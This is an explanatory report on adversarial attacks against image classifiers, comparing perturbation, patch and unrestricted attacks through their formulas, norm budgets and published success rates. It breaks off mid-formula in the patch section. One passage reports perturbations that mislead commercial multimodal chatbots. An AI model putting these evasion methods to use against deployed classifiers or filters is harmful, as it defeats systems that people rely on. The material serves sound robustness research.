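# Perturbation, patch and unrestricted attacks on image classifiers: how the three kinds differ and what each gives up

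## What an adversarial image is and how attacks are sorted into three kinds

An adversarial image is one that an attacker has made so that an image classifier labels it wrongly while people still label it correctly. An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as "banana", "stop sign" or "toaster". In the best-known cases, the attacker alters an ordinary photograph so slightly that people see no difference. *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, a set of MIT lecture notes by Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), shows a photograph of a pig that a classifier labels an airliner after faint noise is added. Researchers often sort attacks into three kinds by the limit the attacker accepts. A perturbation attack may change every pixel, but only slightly. A patch attack may change pixels in any way within a small region, for example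 by putting a garish sticker into the scene. An unrestricted attack may change anything, or create an entirely new picture, provided that people still see a believable picture of the right class.

Researchers disagree about how much the term "adversarial example" should cover. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) defines it broadly as any input that an attacker has designed to make a model err, whatever it looks like. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), uses a narrower definition in its taxonomy of attacks, describing adversarial examples as modified inputs that resemble an original sample. *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (Song, Kushman and colleagues, 2018) counts an input as a potential threat if it fools the classifier without confusing people, however much it differs from any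 existing image. All three kinds of attack belong together only under something like this last definition. In each, the attacker works on the input and leaves the training data and the model alone, which NIST calls evasion.

### What the classifier computes, and how an attacker uses it

A classifier receives an image as an array of numbers. *Superpixel Attack* (2025) uses the usual notation, in which an image with height $H$, width $W$ and $C$ colour channels is a point $x$ in $[0,1]^{H \times W \times C}$. A colour photograph 224 pixels square is therefore 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. Image files often store each number in 8 bits, as Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) note in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, so the smallest change they can record is 1/255 of the full range. The classifier $f$ returns a probability for each class and labels the image with the most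 probable one.

The loss, $L(f(x), y)$, is a number measuring how badly this output fits the correct label $y$. A common choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class. The loss is about 0.03 when that probability is 0.97 and about 4.6 when it is 0.01. Training lowers the loss by adjusting the classifier's parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns an image into probabilities. It uses the gradient, a list with one entry per parameter, to make each adjustment. Each entry gives the rate at which the loss would rise if only that parameter increased slightly. Training moves every parameter a small step in the direction opposite to its entry's sign, then repeats this over many labelled images.

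An attacker reverses the procedure by holding the parameters fixed and optimising over the image, as the lecture notes by Mądry and colleagues show mathematically. The gradient now has one entry for each of the 150,528 numbers in the photograph, and the attacker changes those numbers in the directions that raise the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that this gradient can be computed efficiently with backpropagation, the same algorithm that supplies gradients during training.

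The direction of the noise matters a great deal. According to the same lecture notes, random noise rarely produces a wrong label, while noise along the gradient often does. The notes argue that this is not very surprising, because ordinary training lowers the average loss over images drawn from some distribution and does not account for images chosen to do harm.

### What the attacker wants and knows

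An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a particular wrong label chosen by the attacker. In an example from Gilmer and colleagues, an untargeted attack on an image of a cat can produce any label other than "cat", but a targeted attack might have to produce "dog". The method changes only slightly, since a targeted attacker lowers the loss for the chosen label instead of raising the loss for the correct one. Every targeted success is also an untargeted success, but not the reverse, so a 60% success rate is a stronger result in a targeted experiment than in an untargeted one.

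Attackers also differ in what they know about the victim model, the classifier under attack. NIST defines a white-box attack as one with full knowledge of the system, including its training data and architecture. An attacker who has the parameters can compute the gradient directly. NIST calls this a very strong assumption and says researchers make it mainly to test systems against the worst case. In a black-box attack, the attacker has little or no such knowledge but may be able to submit images and read the results. NIST considers these attacks the most practical because they need only the interface that ordinary users have. In a gray-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the parameters.

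Without the victim's gradient, a black-box attacker can estimate useful directions from many queries, or can attack a substitute model and hope that the attack transfers, meaning that it also works on the victim. Szegedy and colleagues (2013) reported transfer in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, where the same change to an image could fool a second network trained on a different subset of the data. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) also tested transfer in *Adversarial Patch*. They optimised a patch against four classifiers for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and then tried it on a fifth that they had not used to make it.

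### Counting successes

The usual measure is the attack success rate. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in the survey *Beyond Vulnerabilities*, define it as

$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{\text{number of successful adversarial examples}}{\text{total number of adversarial examples}} \times 100\%.$$

Both the numerator and the denominator of this fraction leave room for choice. If an untargeted experiment includes images the classifier already mislabelled, it counts errors the attack did not cause as successes. Song and colleagues' formal definition of a perturbation-based example avoids this by allowing only originals that the classifier labels correctly.

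The definition of success varies even more. For each patch size, Brown and colleagues pasted their patch at random places onto 400 random test images and counted how often the classifier reported the target class. Song and colleagues, using MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, generated 1,000 images for each digit, all of which the victim model mislabelled by construction. They then reported the share that people recognised as the intended digit. Their figure of 88.8% against the stronger of two defences is therefore not directly comparable with a patch's success rate, because it measures people's answers rather than a classifier's.

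The human label is the label people give an image, and it serves as the correct answer. Song and colleagues call its source an oracle. They paid five workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to label each image, and used the majority vote as the human label. Workers could also choose "N/A" if the image looked illegitimate or belonged to no class. On ordinary MNIST digits, the majority vote matched the official label 99.6% of the time, so the procedure was reliable, at least on an easy task.

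In most work on perturbations, the attacker starts from an image with a known label, makes a small change, and assumes that the label is still correct. This assumption is reasonable for very small changes but becomes less safe as the changes grow.

### One formula and three constraint sets

All three kinds of attack share a formula:

$$\max_{x' \in S(x)} L(f(x'), y).$$

In this formula, the attacker searches the constraint set $S(x)$, which contains every image the rules allow in place of $x$, for the image with the highest loss for the correct label $y$. A targeted attacker searches the same set for the image with the lowest loss for the chosen wrong label. The formula comes from *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* by Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), which uses a set of allowed changes to $x$ instead of a set of allowed images. They write that their set "formalizes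 the manipulative power of the adversary".

The constraint set must exclude changes that would alter the label a person gives the image. Without it, the problem would be trivial, because an attacker could replace a photograph of a cat with one of a dog. The loss for "cat" would be very high, but "dog" would be the correct output.

In practice attackers only approximate the maximum, because the loss has many separate peaks over $S(x)$. Mądry and colleagues stress that nobody can be certain a given attack has found the worst image in the set. A failed attack is therefore weak evidence that the set contains no adversarial image.

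For a perturbation attack the constraint set is a norm ball, meaning all images within a fixed distance of the original:

$$S(x) = \{\, x' \in [0,1]^{H \times W \times C} : \lVert x' - x \rVert_p \le \varepsilon \,\}.$$

The norm $\lVert \cdot \rVert_p$ measures the size of the change, and the budget $\varepsilon$ is the largest size allowed. With $p = \infty$, the size is the biggest change to any single number in the image; with $p = 2$, it is the ordinary Euclidean distance. Guo and colleagues illustrate a budget of 4/255 with $p = \infty$, which lets each number change by up to four steps on the 8-bit scale. The classifier VGG-19 correctly labelled their photograph of a robin with 98.23% confidence, but an attack within that budget made it choose a wrong class.

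For a patch attack the constraint set consists of copies of the original with one small region replaced:

$$S(x) = \{\, m \odot p + (1 - m) \odot x : p \in [0,1]^{H \times W \times C},\ m \in M \,\}.$$

Here $p$ is the patch, padded to the size of the image. The mask $m$ is 1 at every pixel the patch covers and 0 elsewhere, $\odot$ multiplies the arrays entry by entry, and $M$ is the set of masks that cover only a small region. *Inconspicuous Adversarial Patches for Fooling Image Recognition Systems on Mobile Devices* (Bai, Luo and Zhao, 2021) uses this masking equation. A 50×50-pixel patch covers about 5% of a 224×224-pixel photograph. The attacker may choose any colours inside the patch but changes nothing outside it. Brown and colleagues wanted one patch that would work in any scene, so they optimised the average result over many photographs, positions and sizes instead of the result on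 a single $x$.

For an unrestricted attack the constraint set refers to people:

$$S(x) = \{\, x' \in \mathcal{O} : o(x') = y \,\}.$$

In the notation of Song and colleagues, $\mathcal{O}$ is the set of images that look realistic to humans and $o$ is the oracle that returns the human label. The original $x$ matters only through its label $y$, so the attacker need not start from an existing photograph. The name "unrestricted" is a little misleading, since a demanding restriction remains. *Concept-based Adversarial Attack* (2025) requires such images to stay faithful to the meaning of the original. *NatADiff* (2025) describes attacks that drop the limit on the size of the change but keep the visible class the same. Usage is still unsettled. *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for testing these images on people, describes discussion in the literature as imprecise and offers a definition that requires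 a reference image, which excludes the images that Song and colleagues made from scratch.

A program can check the first two constraint sets by subtracting the original image and checking the size or location of the difference. No similar calculation can determine whether people find an image believable, so attackers use substitutes for $\mathcal{O}$, such as a generative model (a network that produces new images resembling its training data). Careful researchers then ask people about the results. The sets can also overlap: under Song and colleagues' definitions, every perturbation-based adversarial image is also an unrestricted one.

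### Why attackers accept limits at all

Bai, Luo and Zhao, in their review of earlier work, sort adversarial examples into three kinds "according to the restrictions when crafting adversarial examples". They call the sorting rough, and other researchers divide attacks differently. Guo and colleagues, for example, separate pixel-space, physical and latent-space attacks. Researchers invented the three kinds in roughly the order this report lists them. Szegedy and colleagues posted the first perturbation attack on deep image classifiers in December 2013. Brown and colleagues made the first adversarial patch in 2017, after other researchers had fooled face-recognition software with specially made glasses. Song and colleagues introduced unrestricted adversarial images in 2018.

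Bai and colleagues also explain that attackers work under restrictions so that an attack is impossible, or at least difficult, to detect. This accounts well for the small budget of a perturbation attack but fits patches poorly. Bai and colleagues themselves call existing patches highly conspicuous, and their own method tries to fix this. Brown and colleagues had deliberately not tried to hide their patch. They argued that many systems run without anyone checking each input, and that people who do notice a patch may take it for art.

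Gilmer and colleagues doubt that attackers realistically need to hide their changes in many of the cases that matter. Their example is someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match and wants to evade an automatic copyright filter. The viewers want the attacker to succeed and will tolerate obvious cropping as long as they can still enjoy the fight. The attacker therefore has to preserve the content but has no reason to hide the change.

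Hiding the change and keeping the label a person would give the image are thus separate requirements, and the three kinds of constraint meet them to different degrees. A tiny perturbation budget meets both but leaves the attacker very little room to alter the image. With a patch, the attacker can change a few pixels in any way, but the change is usually in plain sight. In an unrestricted attack, the attacker can change the whole image but has to show that people still agree on what it depicts.

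## Perturbation attacks: small changes spread over the whole image

How much a perturbation attack can do to an image within its budget $\varepsilon$ depends on the norm that measures the change.

### Three norms and what each one allows

Let $\delta = x' - x$ be the change, a list of $n$ numbers with one entry for each value in the image. Its size under the norm $L_p$ is

$$\lVert \delta \rVert_p = \left( \sum_{i=1}^{n} |\delta_i|^p \right)^{1/p}.$$

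Three versions dominate the literature, according to Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*.

The $L_0$ size is the number of pixels that differ from the original. It needs its own definition because the formula breaks down at $p = 0$. An attacker with an $L_0$ budget of 100 can change any 100 pixels to any colours, even if the pixels don't touch. With an $L_2$ budget of $\varepsilon$, the attacker can make a few large changes or many small ones, as long as the sum of their squares stays below $\varepsilon^2$. With an $L_\infty$ budget of $\varepsilon$, the attacker can change any number of values in the image, each by up to $\varepsilon$.

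Two changes to an image can have similar $L_2$ sizes but very different $L_\infty$ sizes. A colour photograph 299 pixels square, the input size of the classifier Inception v3, has 299 × 299 × 3 = 268,203 values. On a 0-to-1 scale, moving every value by 8/255 changes all 89,401 pixels and has an $L_2$ size of about 16.2 and an $L_\infty$ size of about 0.031. Turning 100 scattered black pixels white has an $L_2$ size of about 17.3, but its $L_\infty$ size is 1, the largest possible.

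Budgets vary with the kind of image. Mądry and colleagues used an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.3 on the handwritten digits of MNIST but only 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. People can still read an MNIST digit after a large shift because each pixel records little more than ink or no ink, as Goodfellow and colleagues point out. A budget above 0.5 is too large for any image, because it lets an attacker turn the image into a uniform grey square, as Mądry and colleagues note in criticising an earlier experiment with a budget of 0.7. Neither a classifier nor a person could tell what the original image showed from that square.

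Unlike an $L_2$ budget, an $L_\infty$ budget means the same thing at any resolution. Moving every value by 8/255 gives an $L_2$ size of 16.2 on the large photograph but only 1.7 on a 32 × 32 one.

### One step: the fast gradient sign method

The simplest way to spend an $L_\infty$ budget is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x), y)\big).$$

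The attacker computes the gradient $g = \nabla_x L$ and keeps only the sign of each entry. The attacker then adds $\varepsilon$ to each pixel value whose entry is positive, subtracts $\varepsilon$ from each whose entry is negative, and clips the results to the valid range from 0 to 1.

The sizes of the gradient entries can be discarded because of how the $L_\infty$ norm limits the change. For a small change, the loss rises by roughly $\sum_i g_i \delta_i$, and an $L_\infty$ budget lets the attacker choose each $\delta_i$ separately, anywhere between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$. The sum reaches its maximum, $\varepsilon \sum_i |g_i|$, when every $\delta_i$ is $\varepsilon$ times the sign of $g_i$. Even a value with a tiny gradient entry should move the full distance, because moving it doesn't reduce how far the other values can move.

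One gradient computation was often enough to fool a classifier. On MNIST with $\varepsilon = 0.25$, Goodfellow and colleagues made a one-layer classifier mislabel 99.9% of test images. A deeper network mislabelled 89.4% of its adversarial images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in the wrong answers. They also changed the label that GoogLeNet, a large ImageNet classifier, gave to a photograph by shifting pixel values by the smallest amount an 8-bit file can store.

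### How tiny changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues explain this with a model so simple that the sums can be done by hand. A linear model multiplies each image value by a weight and adds the results to get a score, $w^\top x$. If the attacker moves each value by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the score rises by

$$\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i| = \varepsilon \, m \, n,$$

where $m$ is the average absolute weight and $n$ is the number of values. For the 299 × 299 photograph with $\varepsilon = 8/255$ and an average absolute weight of 0.01, that comes to 0.0314 × 0.01 × 268,203, or about 84. Each value contributes only about 0.0003.

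A shift of 84 is huge. Classifiers usually turn scores into probabilities through an exponential, so a rise of just 5 in one class's score multiplies its odds against another class by about 150. The weight of 0.01 is only an illustration, but weights ten times smaller would still give a shift of 8.4. The number of values, $n$, matters most. On a 32 × 32 colour image, the same weights and budget would move the score by less than 1. As images get larger, the effect of a change with the same $L_\infty$ size grows in proportion to $n$.

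Random noise has little effect because, when the signs are picked at random, the contributions to the same sum mostly cancel. With every weight at plus or minus 0.01, the typical shift is about 0.16 instead of 84, which is smaller by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$, or roughly 518.

Deep networks are not linear models, and researchers disagree about how far the explanation carries over to them. Carlini and Wagner found support for it when they moved in a straight line from original to adversarial images on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The score of the target class changed almost linearly along the way, with a correlation above 0.9. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports evidence against it. Many networks consist of many linear pieces, and if Goodfellow's account held, an image and its FGSM version should lie on the same piece. They did not, and the FGSM direction crossed more pieces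 than a random direction did. The two findings are compatible, since the score's slope can change slightly many times while the overall change stays close to linear. The linear sum therefore helps explain why tiny changes accumulate, but it is unreliable for predicting exactly how far the loss will rise.

### Many steps: projected gradient descent

If the loss bends, the gradient at the original image soon goes out of date. Projected gradient descent (PGD) deals with this by taking short steps and recomputing the gradient after each one:

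$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{S(x)}\Big( x^t + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x^t), y)\big) \Big).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi_{S(x)}$ is the projection, which replaces any image outside the constraint set with the nearest one inside it. For an $L_\infty$ ball, the projection clips each value separately. Suppose a value starts at 100 on the 0-to-255 scale, with a budget of 8 and steps of 2, and its gradient stays positive. The first four steps take it to 102, 104, 106 and 108. The fifth would take it to 110, so the projection returns it to 108. If the gradient later changes sign because other values have moved, the next step takes it down to 106. For an $L_2$ ball, the projection scales the whole change down until its length is $\varepsilon$.

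PGD increases the loss, despite the word "descent" in its name. Mądry and colleagues start it from a random point inside the ball, and against CIFAR-10 classifiers they used steps of 2 with a budget of 8. One of their networks, trained to resist such attacks, labelled 87.3% of unaltered images correctly. With the same budget for every attack, its accuracy fell to 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. Testing with FGSM alone would therefore have overstated the network's accuracy under attack by more than ten points. The gap can be far wider on classifiers without such training. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) used both methods on ResNet-50, a common ImageNet network, with a budget of 16/255. FGSM succeeded on 49.2% of images, and a ten-step version succeeded on 99.6%.

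Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended about as far apart as random points in the ball, yet their final losses were nearly equal, with no outliers. The researchers therefore conjecture that no attack using only gradients will find images with much higher loss than PGD does. They acknowledge that their runs could have missed an isolated peak in the loss.

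### The smallest change that works: Carlini and Wagner's formulation

FGSM and PGD fix the budget and push the loss as high as they can. Carlini and Wagner turn the problem round by fixing the wrong label $t$ and looking for the smallest change that produces it:

$$\min_{\delta} \ \lVert \delta \rVert_p + c \cdot f_t(x + \delta) \quad \text{such that} \quad x + \delta \in [0,1]^n.$$

The first term keeps the change small. The second rewards progress towards the target label, and the constant $c$ sets the exchange rate between them. Their preferred $f_t$ is

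$$f_t(x') = \max\Big( \max_{i \neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\ -\kappa \Big),$$

where $Z(x')_i$ is the classifier's raw score for class $i$, before the conversion to probabilities. This function falls to zero when the target class draws level with its strongest rival. The setting $\kappa$ controls how far ahead the attacker wants the target to be. With $\kappa = 0$ a bare win is enough, and a larger $\kappa$ gives a more confident mistake that is more likely to transfer to other models.

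Carlini and Wagner compared seven versions of the second term and found a threefold difference in the size of the resulting changes. Cross-entropy, the usual choice until then, performed worst. They attribute its poor performance to the constant $c$. An objective built on probabilities can have a tiny gradient near the original image and a much steeper one further away, so no single $c$ keeps the two terms in balance throughout the search. They use binary search to look for the smallest $c$ that still yields the target label.

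The $L_2$ attack keeps the image valid by substituting $\tfrac{1}{2}(\tanh(w) + 1)$ for $x + \delta$ and optimising over $w$, since every real $w$ gives an image value between 0 and 1. At the end, it rounds the values to whole 8-bit levels. Rounding can spoil changes this small, in which case the attack repairs the image by adjusting one value at a time.

The $L_0$ version runs the $L_2$ attack repeatedly. After each run it freezes the pixel that contributed least, and it stops when changing the remaining pixels can no longer fool the classifier. The $L_\infty$ version penalises only changes larger than a threshold, and lowers the threshold step by step.

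On 1,000 photographs that Inception v3 had labelled correctly, all three versions succeeded every time. The table gives the average size of the change.

| Norm | Any wrong label | Random target label | Least likely label |
|---|---|---|---|
| $L_0$ (pixels, of 89,401) | 48 | 410 | 5,200 |
| $L_2$ | 0.32 | 0.96 | 2.22 |
| $L_\infty$ | 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.01 |

An $L_2$ size of 0.32 is about a fiftieth of the 16.2 that an 8/255 budget allows on images of this size. It is enough to change about 6,700 of the 268,203 values by one level each. The usual budgets are therefore far larger than an attacker needs against a classifier with no defence. The $L_2$ and $L_\infty$ attacks that find such small changes were typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier methods, although none took more than a few minutes per image.

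### What the attacker needs

Besides the gradient, these methods depend on three conditions that are easy to overlook in a laboratory. The first is that the attacker must know the exact pixels the classifier will receive. In the linear model, the score rises by 84 only because each pixel's change has the same sign as the weight it is multiplied by. Shifting the picture sideways by one pixel breaks many of those matches.

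The attacker must also be able to edit the image file. Someone uploading their own photograph to a moderation service can do this easily, but someone standing in front of another person's camera cannot. Printing the altered picture and photographing it weakens the effect, which is one reason researchers turned to patches for physical objects.

Finally, as Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) stress in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, an ordinary perturbation is made for one image, and each new image requires solving a new optimisation problem. This is a minor nuisance for a stored photograph, but live video could require a new search for every frame.

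### Universal perturbations: one change for every image

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues removed that last condition. They looked for a single change $v$, within a fixed budget, that changes the classifier's label for most images when added to them. Their algorithm starts with $v = 0$ and goes through a set of training images one at a time. If adding the current $v$ already changes an image's label, the algorithm skips that image. Otherwise, it finds the smallest extra change that would alter the label, adds it to $v$, and projects $v$ back within the budget. It makes several passes and stops when $v$ changes the labels of a chosen share of the images. A new image can then be attacked by adding $v$, without access to the classifier.

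They computed $v$ from 10,000 ImageNet photographs and tested it on 50,000 others. With an $L_\infty$ budget of 10/255, which *A Survey On Universal Adversarial Attack* (2021) calls a popular choice, a single perturbation changed between 77.8% and 93.7% of the labels, depending on the network. These figures include changes to labels that were already wrong. A perturbation computed from only 500 images, fewer than one per class, still changed GoogLeNet's labels for more than 30% of new images.

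A universal perturbation has to be larger than one made for a single photograph. In the $L_2$ experiments of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, it had a length of 2,000 on the 0-to-255 scale. They estimate that a random change would need a length of about 20,000 to fool the classifier on a typical photograph. In theory, this is $\sqrt{d}$ times the length of the smallest change made for that photograph alone, where $d$ is the number of image values. For photographs about 224 pixels square, $\sqrt{d}$ is close to 390, so the smallest individual change has a length of only about 50. The universal perturbation is therefore some 40 times longer than the individual one, and a tenth as long as random noise of similar effect. The true ratio may be lower than 40, because the algorithm looks for any change within the budget, not the smallest one.

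The basic method also gives up some success and control. From a few to 22 images in every hundred keep their label, whereas Carlini and Wagner's individual attacks never failed on Inception v3. The attacker also can't choose which wrong label an image gets. GoogLeNet put most of the altered photographs into a handful of dominant classes.

One change can work on many images because the decision boundaries around different images have a good deal in common. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that the directions of the shortest routes to a wrong label, measured for many photographs, lie largely within a small subspace. A random vector of length 2,000 fooled the classifier on only 10% of images, but a random vector of the same length from a 100-dimensional subspace of this kind fooled it on nearly 38%.

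Different networks share some of this structure. A perturbation computed on VGG-19 fooled each of five other networks on at least 53% of images, although the rate for other pairs of networks was as low as 39%. *X-Transfer Attacks* (2025) extends the idea to CLIP, a family of image encoders that many vision-language systems use to process images. Its universal perturbations, some of them aimed at a chosen target, also worked on other datasets, encoders and tasks.

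### Attacks without the victim's gradient

An attacker who can only submit images might try to measure the gradient by changing one value at a time. For the 299 × 299 photograph, that would take more than 268,000 queries for a single step. Practical attacks commonly use random search instead, changing many values at once and keeping the change if the classifier's output moves toward the attacker's goal. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) distinguishes score-based attacks, where the classifier returns its probabilities, from decision-based attacks, where it returns only a label. Score-based attacks are generally stronger because probabilities can show progress before the label changes. Newer classifiers remain vulnerable to this approach, including vision transformers, which divide the picture into tiles. In *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box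 Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (2026), a new search method with an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.05 needed significantly fewer median queries than the established Square Attack on one such network, ViT-B/16.

Transfer attacks need no queries, but the strongest white-box attack can transfer poorly. In tests by Wang and colleagues, a ten-step attack that fooled ResNet-50 on 99.6% of images fooled a vision transformer on only 7.5%, while single-step FGSM fooled the transformer on 11.9%. The longer search had fitted the change too closely to the model that supplied the gradients. Computing the gradient over many randomly varied versions of the problem corrects this, and the best method they tested fooled the same transformer on 90.6% of images. Transfer may work less well in real conditions. *Old Tricks, New Models* (2026) cites work in which it fell substantially when the substitute's training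 data, architecture or mix of classes differed from the victim's.

Perturbation attacks can also fool commercial chatbots that accept images, although success here means a wrong description instead of a wrong class. *SGHA-Attack* (2026), with a budget of 16/255, reports a 97% fooling rate against OpenAI's GPT-4o. Against Anthropic's Claude 3.5, the fooling rate was 67%, and the attack produced the description the attacker wanted only 26% of the time. Both models are now old, but *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) gives examples of altered images that misled GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 through their ordinary browser interfaces. In one case, all three described a panda as a dog. These examples show that attacks can transfer to recent systems, but not how often they do.

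### Why this became the standard research setting

Much of the appeal of a fixed perturbation limit is practical. Two groups that both report accuracy at $L_\infty$ 8/255 on CIFAR-10 have allowed the same set of images, and they can check that an attacker stayed within it by subtracting the original image from the altered one, without needing human judges.

Even with an exact limit on the size of the change, measured accuracies are not fully comparable, because they depend on how well the attacker searched, and an attack may miss the worst image the limit allows. *AttackBench* (2024) compares more than 100 implementations of gradient attacks under the same limit on calls to the model, and only very few beat all their competitors. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025), which summarises that project, reports that the same attack can perform quite differently in different software libraries.

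That gap is why being able to prove robustness matters so much. Carlini and Wagner describe attacks as giving an upper bound on a classifier's robustness and proofs as giving a lower bound. A norm ball is simple enough for such proofs, and the one for the linear model is very short. No change within the $L_\infty$ ball can move the model's score by more than $\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|$, which was 84 in the example. If the model decides between two classes by whether the score is above or below zero, any photograph scoring above 84 keeps its label under any attack inside the ball, including those nobody has invented yet. Proofs for deep networks are much more complicated, but the claim has the same form. Mądry and colleagues built their training method around it, because a low loss on every allowed change means that no allowed attack succeeds.

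The norm ball is not a realistic picture of what attackers do. Mądry and colleagues chose it to stand in for visual similarity and called for richer measures. Carlini and Wagner say no distance measure matches human perception perfectly, and they adopted the three norms largely because earlier researchers had used them.

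## Patch attacks: any change inside a small region

A patch attack limits the area an attacker may change, not how far each pixel value can move.

### The masking equation

The attacker pastes the patch over part of the picture:

$$x' = m \odot p + (1 - m) \odot x.$$

As before, $x$ is the original image, $p$ is the patch padded to the same size, $m$ is the mask (1 under the patch, 0 elsewhere), and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Suppose a value is 0.2 in the original image and 0.9 in the patch. Under the patch, the result is 1 × 0.9 + 0 × 0.2 = 0.9, so the patch value replaces the original. Outside the patch, the patch term is zero and the value stays at 0.2.

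A patch attack replaces the pixels in a region, whereas a perturbation attack adds to them. The original pixels under the patch don't affect the result, so an attacker can finish the patch before knowing which photograph it will go into.

Bai and colleagues trace patches back to an extreme $L_0$ attack that changes a single pixel. Changing one pixel is enough to fool a classifier on most of the 32 × 32 images in CIFAR-10, as Brown and colleagues note, but it has little effect on a large photograph. A patch changes a block of neighbouring pixels, which an attacker can print as a sticker.

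### What a small region can do to the score

The linear model from the previous section gives a first idea of how much an attacker loses by giving up the rest of the image. A 40 × 40 patch on a 299 × 299 photograph covers 1,600 of 89,401 pixels, or about 1.8%, and contains 4,800 values. If the covered area is mid-grey, each value can move by 0.5 in either direction. With the same average weight of 0.01, the score moves by

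$$4{,}800 \times 0.5 \times 0.01 = 24,$$

against 84 for a change of 8/255 to every value in the image. Each value under the patch contributes about 16 times as much as a value in the whole-image attack, but there are 56 times fewer of them. A patch of 75 × 75 pixels, about 6% of the photograph, would draw level.

The mid-grey starting point doesn't matter much. A black value can rise by 1 but can't fall, so if half the weights are positive, the average useful movement is still 0.5.

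These calculations compare budgets, not success rates. A shift of either 24 or 84 would be more than enough to change most labels. The linear model also leaves out two advantages a patch attacker has against a real network. The attacker can put the patch where the classifier is most sensitive, and can fill it with strong, full-contrast local features such as fur, eyes or stitching.

### A patch for one photograph

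Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg (2018), in *LaVAN*, began with the simplest case, a patch made for one photograph and one position. They attacked Inception v3 with a 42 × 42 pixel patch, about 2% of the image, placed near a corner so that it would not cover the main object. They used gradient steps on the patch's pixels to raise the target class's raw score relative to the original class's.

In this first experiment, the patch's values could go outside the valid range from 0 to 1. No image file can store such values, so the experiment is more a test of the network than a usable attack. Over about 100 random combinations of photograph, target class and corner, the network chose the target class 91% of the time and any wrong class, including the target, 98% of the time.

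The patches were fragile. When Karmon and colleagues moved one by a single pixel, the network returned to the original label with high confidence. A patch also failed on another photograph unless they copied a border of the surrounding picture along with it. The optimisation had used only one alignment of patch and background, and the result depended on both.

### Expectation over transformation

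The usual remedy is expectation over transformation (EOT), which Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, introduced for perturbations. Since a new camera angle or dimmer light changes the pixels that reach the classifier, EOT optimises the average result over many possible versions of the image:

$$\max_{x'} \ \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim T}\big[\log P(\hat{y} \mid \tau(x'))\big] \quad \text{such that} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim T}\big[d(\tau(x'), \tau(x))\big] \le \varepsilon, \quad x' \in [0,1]^n.$$

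A transformation $\tau$ turns the attacker's image into the one that reaches the classifier, for example by rotating it 10° and darkening it slightly. $T$ is the range of transformations the attacker expects and how likely each one is. $P(\hat{y} \mid \tau(x'))$ is the probability the classifier then gives to the target label $\hat{y}$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over $T$. The constraint limits the average distance $d$ between the altered and original images after both undergo the same transformation. Athalye and colleagues measured this distance in a colour space where it roughly matches the difference people perceive.

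The logarithm heavily penalises an image for views in which the target probability is low. With two equally likely views, an image that gets a target probability of 0.9 in both has an average log-probability of about −0.11. One that gets 0.99 in the first view and 0.01 in the second averages about −2.31. The first image therefore scores much higher on the objective, even though the second does slightly better in one view.

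Nobody can compute the average exactly over a continuous range of views, so the attacker samples it:

1. Draw a batch of random transformations and apply each one to the current image.
2. Compute the gradient of the objective through each transformation, back to the pixels of $x'$.
3. Average these gradients and take a step.
4. Draw new transformations and repeat.

Because the draws keep changing, the image's effect can't depend on one particular alignment. The second step requires a transformation with a usable gradient. Shifts, rotations, rescaling and changes of brightness all have the form $\tau(x) = Ax + b$, where the matrix $A$ rearranges and mixes pixels and $b$ adds a fixed amount. Rendering a coloured 3D object in a known pose also has this form, since each pixel on the screen is a weighted sum of pixels in the object's surface pattern. In practice, Athalye and colleagues replaced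 the hard limit on distance with a penalty to avoid a complicated projection.

EOT was tested on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, each altered toward a random target class and shown under 1,000 random combinations of rescaling, rotation, shift, brightness and noise. Inception v3 gave the target label 96.4% of the time. For rendered 3D objects, it did so 83.4% of the time on average.

Athalye and colleagues report that robustness to a wider range of transformations generally requires a larger change to the image. In a perturbation attack, that extra change soon becomes visible. A patch attacker has already accepted a visible change and can use as much contrast as the patch allows. EOT makes the attack robust only to the transformations in $T$, which are the attacker's guess at what will occur.

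### One patch for every scene

Brown and colleagues extended the average to include the photograph itself:

$$\hat{p} = \arg\max_{p} \ \mathbb{E}_{x \sim X,\ \tau \sim T,\ l \sim L}\big[\log P(\hat{y} \mid A(p, x, l, \tau))\big].$$

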